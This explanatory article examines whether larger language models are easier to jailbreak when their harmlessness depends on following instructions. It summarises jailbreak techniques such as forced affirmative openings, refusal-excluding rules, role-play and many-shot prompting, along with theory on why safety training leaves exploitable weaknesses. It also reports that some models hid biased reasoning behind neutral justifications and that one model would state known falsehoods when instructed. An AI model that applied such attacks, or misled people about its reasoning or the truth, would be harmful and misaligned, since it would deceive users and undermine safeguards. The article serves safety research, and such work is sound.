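# Harmlessness that depends on following instructions, and whether it makes larger language models easier to jailbreak

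## What it means for a model's harmlessness to depend on instructions

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers want the models to be useful and also harmless, meaning that they tend to avoid harmful output, such as biased answers or help with dangerous requests. Part of this harmlessness comes from the ability to follow instructions, since a model that follows instructions well can follow an instruction to avoid harm. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which makes them easier to steer towards good behaviour. But an attacker can write instructions too, so the same ability might also make larger models easier to steer towards bad behaviour.

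### How a model learns to follow instructions

Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, they run huge amounts of text through a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that it predicts the next token better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this involves processing billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it gets, so it may well follow a question with another question.

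Instruction tuning deals with this by training the base model further on a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses, until it answers the questions it is asked.

Preference training usually follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers rated higher by them or by a second model that predicts their ratings. Developers also use this stage for safety, by rewarding refusals of dangerous requests. A finished chatbot has therefore been trained for language modelling, instruction-following and safety. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that these goals can conflict.

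The size of a model is the number of its weights, also called parameters. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, using the same human feedback data for all of them. Size was a fair measure of ability for years, but it is a worse one now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation at the time of use. The count itself has also become ambiguous, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two downloadable models, one with 116.8 billion parameters that uses 5.1 billion per token, and one with 20.9 billion that uses 3.6 billion. The larger model is more than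 five times the size of the smaller in total parameters, but less than one and a half times the size in parameters used per token.

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. If a prompt lists a dozen English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will probably supply the French. Researchers call each example a shot. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) traces the first demonstration to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and treats the ability as one that appears only in sufficiently large models. The number of shots is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes context windows growing from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million in some models a little over a year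 later. In the French example, the model continues a pattern without being told to translate. This is different from obeying a command, and an attacker can exploit either behavior.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it was trained to refuse. The attacker takes a request the model would refuse and rewrites it, or surrounds it with other text, until the model gives an on-topic response.

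Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Many-shot jailbreaking works through in-context learning. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant behaving harmfully, and the model continues the pattern.

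The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. A person or an automated system, called the judge, decides which attempts count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score also depends on the number of tries, because many studies count a request as a success if any one of several tries works. An attack with a 1% chance on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The number 392 comes from a real comparison of two attacks on the same model, in which the attack with 392 responses per request scored 89% and the one with a single response per request scored 31%.

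Judges add errors of their own. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two systems that each give way half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system's answers. Anyone comparing a large model with a small one should worry about this, since the two may well write harmful answers that differ in length and style.

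Researchers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to text can use a more sensitive measure, the negative log-likelihood of a response. This is minus the logarithm of the response's probability, so a lower number means a more likely response. Suppose an attack raises the probability of a particular harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A test with a few hundred tries will almost certainly record zero successes before and after, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 9.2 (using natural logarithms). Anil, Durmus and colleagues rely on the measure for this reason in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. But it scores only particular wordings. A model might be very unlikely to give one scripted answer and still readily produce some other harmful answer, so the measure is better for following a trend than for estimating how often a model misbehaves.

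### Three grounds for harmlessness

A model can be harmless for different reasons. The simplest is incapacity. For example, a model that knows no chemistry can't help someone make a poison, even if it tries to answer. Another is trained refusal, where the model could do the harm but safety training has taught it to usually decline requests of that kind. Sometimes a model avoids harm because it is following an instruction, or a norm that it learned in training and can apply. This last kind can be called instruction-conditional harmlessness, which is a descriptive label rather than an established term.

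The prompt can switch instruction-conditional harmlessness on and off, as a mild example shows. Ganguli and colleagues gave models a sentence in which a nurse tells a patient that a shift is about to end, with the pronoun before "shift" left blank. The stereotypical answer is "her". They repeated this for 60 occupations and measured how the models' preference for female pronouns correlated with the real share of women in each job. With no further instruction, the correlation stayed near 0.5. When they added a sentence asking for an answer free of gender stereotyping, the correlation in the larger models moved towards zero. When they instead added a sentence stating the odds with which to use female and male pronouns, it moved towards 1. Each model's weights were the same under all three prompts.

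This example is mild. Ganguli and colleagues leave open whether pronouns should ignore employment statistics or match them, and the instruction that produced the pattern was not an attack. But the mechanism still matters here, because a model that drops a stereotype when a sentence in the prompt asks it to has no evident protection against another sentence that asks for something harmful.

How a model's harmlessness responds to an attack should depend on what produces it. If the model is incapable of a harmful task, rewording the request won't change that, although an attacker could paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. Trained refusal should persist without the safety instruction and fail only under a working jailbreak. Instruction-conditional harmlessness can disappear when the instruction is removed or when the model follows a conflicting one instead. It is less clear how a learned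 norm would respond. The norm is in the weights, so the model needs no reminder of it, but the model still has to judge whether the norm applies, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgement with a false story about the circumstances.

Real models combine all three. For the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining text so that the models would be less able to provide it. It trained the models to refuse illicit requests. It also trained them to rank instructions by source, so that a system message (standing text from whoever runs the service) outranks the developer's message, and the developer's outranks the user's. The results suggest that a model can match another at refusing illicit requests but be worse at ranking instructions. On a test with known jailbreaks, the larger gpt-oss model did about as well as o4-mini, another OpenAI model,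 and both gave safe responses in roughly 98 to 99% of cases. When a user's message tried to override a system message and make the model say a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss resisted in 78% of cases and o4-mini in 92%. A company that relied on a system message to control gpt-oss would get less protection than the refusal scores suggest.

Trained refusal and instruction-following are also hard to separate in practice. OpenAI taught these models to refuse through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. The resulting refusals are arguably both trained behavior and obedience to a remembered instruction.

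Some developers build the mixture in on purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, which separate hard rules from defaults. No user or developer may override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Instructions can change defaults. For example, the model should ordinarily avoid abusing people, but if a user asks for a roasting, it should generally oblige. So OpenAI designed part of its models' harmlessness so that instructions can switch it off. It intends the hard rules to be fixed, but it has to train them into the model, and it concedes that its models do not yet fully match the document. Anthropic describes a similar split in its constitution for Claude. Anthropic wants the model to understand the reasons for good behaviour and apply broad principles, and it keeps a few "hard constraints"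 for the highest stakes.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The question of whether dependence on instructions makes larger models easier to jailbreak contains three claims, and they need different evidence:

- (a) Harmlessness that comes from instructions improves with model size.
- (b) Vulnerability to attacks through instruction-following or in-context learning grows with model size.
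- (c) The first causes the second. Larger models are easier to attack in these ways because their harmlessness depends on instructions.

Ganguli and colleagues provide direct evidence for claim (a). They found that models with about 22 billion parameters or more could reduce their own bias when asked. Claim (b) would be a case of inverse scaling, where results get worse as models get larger. Its best-known support comes from Anil and colleagues, who found that larger models in one family tended to need fewer harmful examples before they complied. These two findings make claim (c) seem plausible, but they don't establish it.

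(a) and (b) can both be true even if (c) is false. Suppose that larger models are better at in-context learning, and that many-shot attacks need nothing else. Then a larger model would be easier to attack this way even if its harmlessness rested entirely on trained refusal. It would also be better at avoiding harm when asked to, but that would be a separate effect of its size. Anthropic's explanation of the result on size also doesn't involve dependence on safety instructions. Larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks, and if in-context learning underlies the attack, that would account for the result.

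A proper test of claim (c) would compare two models of equal size and ability, one that avoids some harm because a system message forbids it and one that avoids it because it was trained to refuse. If the first model yields sooner under the same attack, dependence on instructions contributes to its vulnerability. If both yield at the same point, that is evidence against claim (c), however large models compare with small ones.

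In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who tests the safeguards of commercial models, attributes improvements in those safeguards mainly to developers' effort and investment, not to the models' capability. A new large model may therefore resist attacks better than an old small one because its developer spent more on defending it. This could also make claim (b) look false in a comparison of commercial systems, even if size by itself did make models more vulnerable.

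### What "more vulnerable" can mean

Claim (b) is also ambiguous. A model may be more vulnerable in that each attempt is more likely to succeed. Attack success rate measures this, provided that every model gets the same number of tries.

One model may be more vulnerable than another because jailbreaking it takes less effort, measured in examples, hours or money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that work across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested, so asking only whether a system can be jailbroken would not distinguish between them. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that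 a universal jailbreak cost $58 to find for the weakest of four leading models and would cost more than $14,000 for the two strongest.

An attack's chance of success is related to the effort it takes. If an attacker can retry freely and the tries are independent, an attack that works once in a hundred times takes about a hundred tries to succeed. But when the effort goes into inventing the attack, its success rate doesn't indicate how much effort it took. A jailbreak that takes an expert a week to find may then work nearly every time.

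The remaining sense is how much damage a model can do once it has been jailbroken. A jailbroken model that knows little, or that an elaborate attack has confused, may give a useless answer, which can still count as a success in the same way as an expert one. The model's ability plainly matters here. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, compared with 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. A model can therefore become harder to jailbreak but more dangerous once jailbroken. If a new model takes forty times as long to break and then answers at nearly full strength, whether it is more vulnerable than its predecessor depends on how many attackers have the time.

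## Experiments in which larger models avoid harm when told to

The best-known evidence that larger models are better at avoiding harm on request comes from a February 2023 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. They started from earlier observations that larger models sometimes show worse social biases than smaller ones but are also better at a wide range of tasks. So perhaps a large model could correct its own bias if asked to, an ability they called moral self-correction.

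### The 2023 experiments

The experimenters tested models of eight sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, all trained to be helpful assistants. They tested each size after 50 steps of preference training and then after every hundred steps up to 1,000, which let them separate the effect of size from the effect of training. The models answered the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the question. In the second, it also included a request for an answer that was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. In the third, the model first wrote out how it might avoid bias, and then answered with that text in the prompt. The prompts never included a definition of bias or any information about how the experimenters would score it.

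One test used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine social dimensions such as age, religion and disability. For example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A model that relies on a stereotype about age will pick the grandfather. The bias score for questions like this is

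(1 − A) × (2B − 1),

where A is the share of questions on which the model correctly answers "unknown" and B is the share of its remaining answers that match the stereotype. A model that answers "unknown" 60% of the time, and picks the stereotyped answer in three-quarters of the other cases, scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

That is roughly the highest score the models reached without an instruction. The score stayed near zero up to 22 billion parameters, then rose abruptly. The instruction reversed this trend. At 175 billion parameters, it lowered the bias score by about 43%, and adding written reasoning brought the reduction to about 84%. More preference training also lowered the score in every condition, most strongly when the prompt contained the instruction alone.

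The pronoun test uses sentences from the Winogender dataset about people in different occupations, such as a nurse whose shift is about to end. When the largest model was given the instruction and reasoned in writing, its pronouns showed almost no link to employment statistics. It mostly used "their" and otherwise chose "his" and "her" about equally, although the prompt had suggested neither approach. When the prompt instead gave the odds for each occupation, the same model's pronouns matched them closely. Preference training made no clear difference on this test.

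For the last test, Ganguli and colleagues built a benchmark from a survey of American law students. In each prompt, a law professor describes an applicant's race, sex, test score and grades, and asks the model whether to admit the applicant to a class. The experimenters changed only the race and measured how much the model's probability of saying yes changed. Without an instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

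The instruction asked for a decision in no way based on race, so the model overshot. The size and direction of its bias depended heavily on how long it was trained. With the instruction but no written reasoning, the largest model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps of preference training, treated the two groups equally at around 600 steps, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which outcome is best, since that depends on the context and on local law. But a professor who wanted equal treatment would have got it only if training had happened to stop at around 600 steps.

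### Whether the ability needs 22 billion parameters

Ganguli and colleagues believe their threshold falls at 22 billion parameters because models of about this size have become good enough at following instructions and at learning concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination from their training text. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the two abilities separately.

The threshold is also less clear than it sounds. On BBQ, the smaller models had bias scores near zero, so an instruction had almost no bias to reduce. They got fewer questions right than the larger models did, but their mistakes went against the stereotype about as often as with it. On law-school admissions, models below 52 billion parameters showed little difference between Black and white applicants, with or without the instruction. So in two of the three tests, the instruction could only show an effect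 in models large enough to show the bias. Winogender gives better evidence for a threshold, because the smaller models did show a bias there, and the instruction only began to reduce it at 22 billion parameters.

Later work found the ability in much smaller models. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models from 355 million to 70 billion parameters on Winogender and four parts of BBQ. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters became fairer when the prompt asked for it. A model with 1 billion parameters got worse, and the two smallest couldn't answer in the right format. Microsoft's Phi-3, the 3.8-billion-parameter model, did better on BBQ than Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which was 18 times its size. Liu and colleagues attribute Phi-3's result to its safety training.

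This lowers the threshold but doesn't remove the effect of size. It also isn't directly comparable with the 2023 result. The seven models came from four families with different training, because no openly available family covered the whole range. Liu and colleagues also scored BBQ by the share of correct answers, which can improve even when the bias score is already zero. Their results do show that a well-trained small model can beat a much larger one, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation.

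More recent experiments had similar results. *Self-Debias* (2026) compares a model trained on examples of biased answers being corrected with a control model trained on the same unbiased answers without those examples. The two performed about equally well when answering directly but differed sharply when correcting an earlier answer. Developers can therefore teach self-correction as a separate skill. In *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026), three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters answered BBQ questions again after being asked to remove bias. Their bias scores did not fall consistently with size, and one of the two 70-billion-parameter models had the highest average bias score of the three.

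The benefit of written reasoning has held up better. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) compared several ways of prompting models to be less biased and found that written reasoning worked best in most cases. But of the models Liu and colleagues tested, only the largest gained from it on every task.

### The same ability works in both directions

The Winogender result shows most clearly that larger models kept more closely to whichever standard the prompt set. Ganguli and colleagues describe the larger models as "increasingly corrigible", which here means easier to steer. They also warn that someone could invert their techniques to create unethical outputs, and suggest that experimenters could test this as a further condition.

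Nobody in these experiments tried to make a model misbehave, so the results are not direct evidence about attacks. The experiments also concern bias, and a model that readily changes the pronouns it uses on request might still refuse to help with a weapon, since developers train specifically for that refusal. The experiments support claim (a), that harmlessness that comes from following instructions improves with size, at least for bias and within one family of models. They did not test claim (b), that vulnerability grows with size.

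Liu, Xue and colleagues tested the inverted instruction by asking their models for biased answers. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters became less fair on every test. The 13-billion-parameter model became less fair on Winogender but fairer than usual on BBQ questions about religion and physical appearance. Phi-3 showed the opposite pattern. If obedience to bad instructions simply grew with size, the 13-billion-parameter model's results should have fallen between those of the other two Llama 2 models.

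*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests both directions more cleanly. Six models of 2.6 to 7 billion parameters each wrote an action for a character in a short story, then revised it either to respect a social norm or to violate it. An automated classifier estimated the probability that the action respected the norm. The average started between 0.85 and 0.92, rose to about 0.99 when the models were told to respect the norm, and fell below 0.1 when they were told to violate it. A brief request for toxic language raised the average toxicity score only from about 0.02 to between 0.09 and 0.23, but a longer request that spelled out what to include raised it to between 0.60 and 0.88.

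Lee and colleagues also recorded how each instruction changed a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and compared that change with the direction that separates moral from immoral text. Good and bad instructions shifted the activations in opposite ways along this direction. When the experimenters added the recorded change directly to a model's activations, with no instruction in the prompt, its behaviour also changed. This suggests that requests for good and bad behaviour work through much the same internal mechanism, as one would expect if this kind of harmlessness were a form of instruction-following.

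These results don't show that a larger model is easier to steer toward harm. Two of the six models belonged to the same family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Under the bad instruction, the 3-billion-parameter version's score fell to 0.03 and the 7-billion-parameter version's to 0.09, so the larger model was slightly more resistant. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this pair does not support claim (b). Neither model's prompt included a safety instruction that competed with the harmful one, and testing that would take a different kind of experiment.

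### Whether the models recognise what they correct

Some critics accept that the behaviour is real but doubt that the models understand the norm. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. On BBQ questions about age where the context does not supply the answer, its accuracy rose from 59% to 87% with repeated instructions, and to 99% when written reasoning was added. The researchers then asked the model to name the group that the question stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias they examined, it did worse at this after correcting itself than without self-correction. They concluded that the model had improved its answers without becoming more sensitive to what was wrong with them.

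In a follow-up, *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that at most 67% of successful corrections came with a correct answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the text stereotyped a particular group. Guessing would get about half of these right. They also trained small models on different kinds of text to see which improved self-correction. Text that described how to act fairly helped. A passage explaining where a stereotype came from did not, and it lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about age from 84% to 79%. This is easier to explain if the models have learned a shortcut such as "when the prompt mentions bias, don't choose a person" than if they correct themselves by recognising stereotypes.

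Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, interpret the evidence differently. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, they argue that repeated instructions activate moral concepts inside the model, which makes it less uncertain, and that its performance then settles at a stable level. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a concept can influence an answer even if the model can't name the group concerned.

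If a model is avoiding a choice as a shortcut, it should also do so on questions where that is the wrong answer. BBQ includes such questions, with extra context that supplies the answer. For instance, the context might say that the grandson was struggling with the app. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on questions with and without this extra context, first with no instruction and then with a debiasing instruction and written reasoning.

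| Model | Accuracy when the context omits the answer | Accuracy when the context gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% → 62% | 44% → 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% → 85% | 77% → 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% → 98% | 89% → 71% |

All three models became more accurate on the first kind of question and less accurate on the second, because they answered "unknown" more often on both. The BBQ bias score for the second kind excludes "unknown" answers, so it doesn't get worse when a model answers "unknown" to a question it could have answered. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports the same trade-off for other debiasing prompts.

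This weakens the 2023 result somewhat but doesn't overturn it. Ganguli and colleagues also found that when the context gave the answer, accuracy was highest without the instruction and lowest with written reasoning, but they judged accuracy high enough in every condition for the bias scores to be meaningful. Yang and colleagues found a sign that stronger models rely less on the format of the question. When they removed the "unknown" option, GPT-3.5 Turbo still declined to choose in 98% of the cases where the context omitted the answer, while the two 7-billion-parameter models declined in about 3%.

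### How the effect holds up in newer models

If models rely on shortcuts, the effect may also fail when the setting changes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested this with job applications, using commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet and several open ones. Each model was given pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender, and one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no bias. But when the prompt also included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

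This tilt resembles the overshoot on law-school admissions, but the main results average over the four instructions, so they can't show whether the instructions caused it. The tilt wasn't visible in the models' written reasoning, which justified biased decisions on neutral-sounding grounds. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models' activations to neutralise information about race and gender, which kept the gap below 2.5% in every setting. Ordinary business text was enough to undo the effect of the instruction, even though no one was attacking the models.

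Developers nevertheless rely on instructions to prevent more serious harms than bias. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new Claude models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and had room for improvement on child safety. It addressed these problems largely by updating the system prompt of its chat service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. The same model was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow a system-prompt instruction to say something it knew was false, when it judged the harm to be low.

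## Theoretical reasons why instruction-following and in-context learning could weaken harmlessness

The experiments on bias did not test whether larger models are easier to attack. Three theoretical arguments suggest that safety training leaves weaknesses, and that a model's own abilities help an attacker exploit them. The first starts from the conflict between training goals, the second treats a model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and the third, which is the most precise, treats the examples in a prompt as evidence that the model uses. These arguments explain fairly well why jailbreaks exist, but they are much less helpful on the effect of model size.

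### Conflicts built into training

Wei and colleagues explain how competing objectives, the conflict between a model's safety training and the rest of its training, can lead to a jailbreak. Suppose a prompt makes a harmful request and also asks the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Writing the phrase is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless requests, so the model writes it. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model is then less likely to refuse the harmful request.

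Wei and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-4 with 32 dangerous requests. An attack of this kind got harmful answers to 22% of them, but only 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the enthusiastic phrase. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the experimenters reversed the rules. So the content of the added instructions matters, not just the presence of extra text.

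Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to follow instructions in an unusual format that none of its safety examples used, and then answer a dangerous request written in that format.

Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up will not fix either weakness. They say competing objectives come from what the training optimises. The method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, rewards good answers, but it also rewards predicting ordinary text well and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. A larger model trained this way faces the same trade-off, and Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining to avoid it.

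Wei and colleagues expect that scale could make mismatched generalisation worse, because each new ability is another thing safety training must cover. For instance, GPT-4 could follow encoded requests that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand. The problem grows only if safety training fails to keep up with the model's abilities, which is why they call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

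### Whether larger models should lose the conflict more often

For competing objectives, the argument implies only that the conflict persists. Larger models are better at following instructions, but it doesn't follow that they will comply with the attacker more often, as a little algebra shows.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known result about training that maximises a reward while penalising distance from the base model. The ideal outcome of such training is

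π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, π_base is the same probability before this training, r is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for a harmful answer h by the formula for a refusal s gives the odds of a harmful answer:

π(h|x) / π(s|x) = [π_base(h|x) / π_base(s|x)] × e^(−(r(x,s) − r(x,h))/λ).

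The attacker tries to raise the first factor, and safety training lowers the second. Suppose an attack makes the base model 1,000 times more likely to comply than to refuse, refusing earns 5 points more reward than complying, and λ is 0.5. The second factor is then about 1 in 22,000, and the trained model complies about 4% of the time, if it can only comply or refuse. A larger base model might follow the attacker's instructions more reliably and raise the first factor to 100,000. Compliance would then rise to 82%. But the developer might also train the larger model with a reward model that more reliably detects that the disguised request is harmful. If that widened the reward gap from 5 points to 7.3, compliance would fall back to about 4%.

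So the outcome depends on which factor grows faster, not just on whether there is a conflict. The formula is also an idealisation. It assumes that the reward shapes behaviour on every prompt, which isn't true in mismatched generalisation, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two common training methods fall well short of the ideal.

Wei and colleagues' own results count against the simple version of the argument, because they show that a model can get better at following instructions without getting easier to attack through them. Two attacks that exploit instruction-following worked less often on GPT-4 than on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, and a malicious system prompt worked on 88% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 53% with GPT-4. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since GPT-4 also had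 extensive safety training. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack, but other kinds of attack still worked on it.

### Why a tiny chance of bad behaviour may be enough

The formula for ideal training multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/λ), which can make the response extremely rare but never impossible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines what this property implies for systems that also rely on filters with limited computing power. A theorem by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) shows why this property matters for jailbreaks.

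Their framework, Behaviour Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. They then write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. You can picture the split as sorting the sources of the training text into two piles.

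A prompt s changes these weights. By Bayes' theorem, the new weight of the ill-behaved component is

αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)].

A polite writer would almost never produce a long, rude monologue, so when the prompt is one, nearly all the weight moves to P₋ and the model continues rudely. *Blink of an eye* (2025) reaches the same condition for a jailbreak, which is that the unaligned component must give the text a much higher probability than the aligned one does. This also helps explain why monitors that look for improbable text can catch some jailbreaks.

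Wolf and colleagues need two main assumptions for their theorem. Text drawn from P₋ must keep favouring P₋ over P₊, by more than β per sentence on average (measured as a difference in log probability), however long the text already is. And the average score of P₋ must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

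(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Because the required prompt length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, safety training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to the prompt. For Meta's LLaMA models and behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) could be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the extremes of these ranges give prompts of between one and seven sentences. When ln(1/α) is 30, α is about one in ten trillion, so a few sentences could be enough to elicit a behaviour that the model would practically never show by itself.

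They also tested this by fine-tuning a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable, sampling text from the copy, and feeding that text to the original. Their fitted values predicted that about three sentences would be enough, and the actual number was similar.

The theorem proves that a prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model. The disagreeable copy was a substitute for P₋, but someone who can fine-tune a copy to misbehave can use that copy directly. Against a closed commercial system, an attacker would have to find the prompt some other way, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that search might take. The prompt length it gives is only an upper bound, so shorter prompts may exist. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model writes, which is much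 less than a complete and correct answer to a dangerous question.

### Safety instructions and preference training in the mixture

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to a model with a safety instruction at the start of its prompt. Under some further assumptions, the attack has to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction. In their experiment, a default safety prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more text to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies.

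In this framework, refusal training lowers α, and a safety instruction lowers the weight of P₋ at the point where the attack begins. An attacker can overcome either one with a finite amount of additional text. Claim (c) requires harmlessness to be especially fragile when it depends on instructions, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is.

Wolf and colleagues estimated β for Llama 2 before and after preference training, and found it was about five times larger in the trained chat model for both behaviours they tested. Preference training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each sentence of an attack shifts the weights further. If β rises fivefold, ln(1/α) must also rise fivefold to keep the main term of the formula constant. For example, α would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

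This result is intriguing but weak. The estimates rely on fine-tuned substitutes for the two components, and Wolf and colleagues leave the idea as an open conjecture. The result also does not mean that preference training does harm overall, since the base model was already easy to provoke.

The theorem does not predict whether larger models are easier to jailbreak. A larger model might represent good and bad behaviour more distinctly, which would raise β and shorten the attack. But better safety training might give it a smaller α, which would lengthen the attack. To find out, researchers would have to measure both α and β.

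### Examples as evidence

The same reasoning gives a more exact prediction for many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker's text consists of separate examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats in-context learning as repeated updating by Bayes' theorem. At first, the language model's probability is spread over the tasks the prompt might call for, and each example concentrates it further on one task.

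Take two possible tasks, answering harmfully (+) and answering safely (−). Let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the probabilities that the model gives them before it sees any examples. Let P⁺ be the probability of a harmful example if the task is to answer harmfully, and P⁻ its probability if the task is to answer safely. If the examples are independent and equally informative, the probability of the harmful task after n of them is

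ρ⁺(P⁺)^n / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^n + ρ⁻(P⁻)^n].

The expression for the safe task has the same denominator, with ρ⁻(P⁻)^n on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators and leaves the posterior odds:

(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)^n.

Real models may learn more or less from an example than one full update, so Arora and colleagues replace n with Kn, where K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples:

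posterior odds = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn).

The tipping point comes when both tasks are equally likely, so that the odds equal 1. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n* = ln(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / (K × ln(P⁺/P⁻)).

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers. In every row, a harmful example is 1.2 times as likely under the harmful task as under the safe one.

| Starting probability of the harmful task | K | Tipping point (examples) | Probability after 50 examples | After 100 | After 200 |
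|---|---|---|---|---|---|
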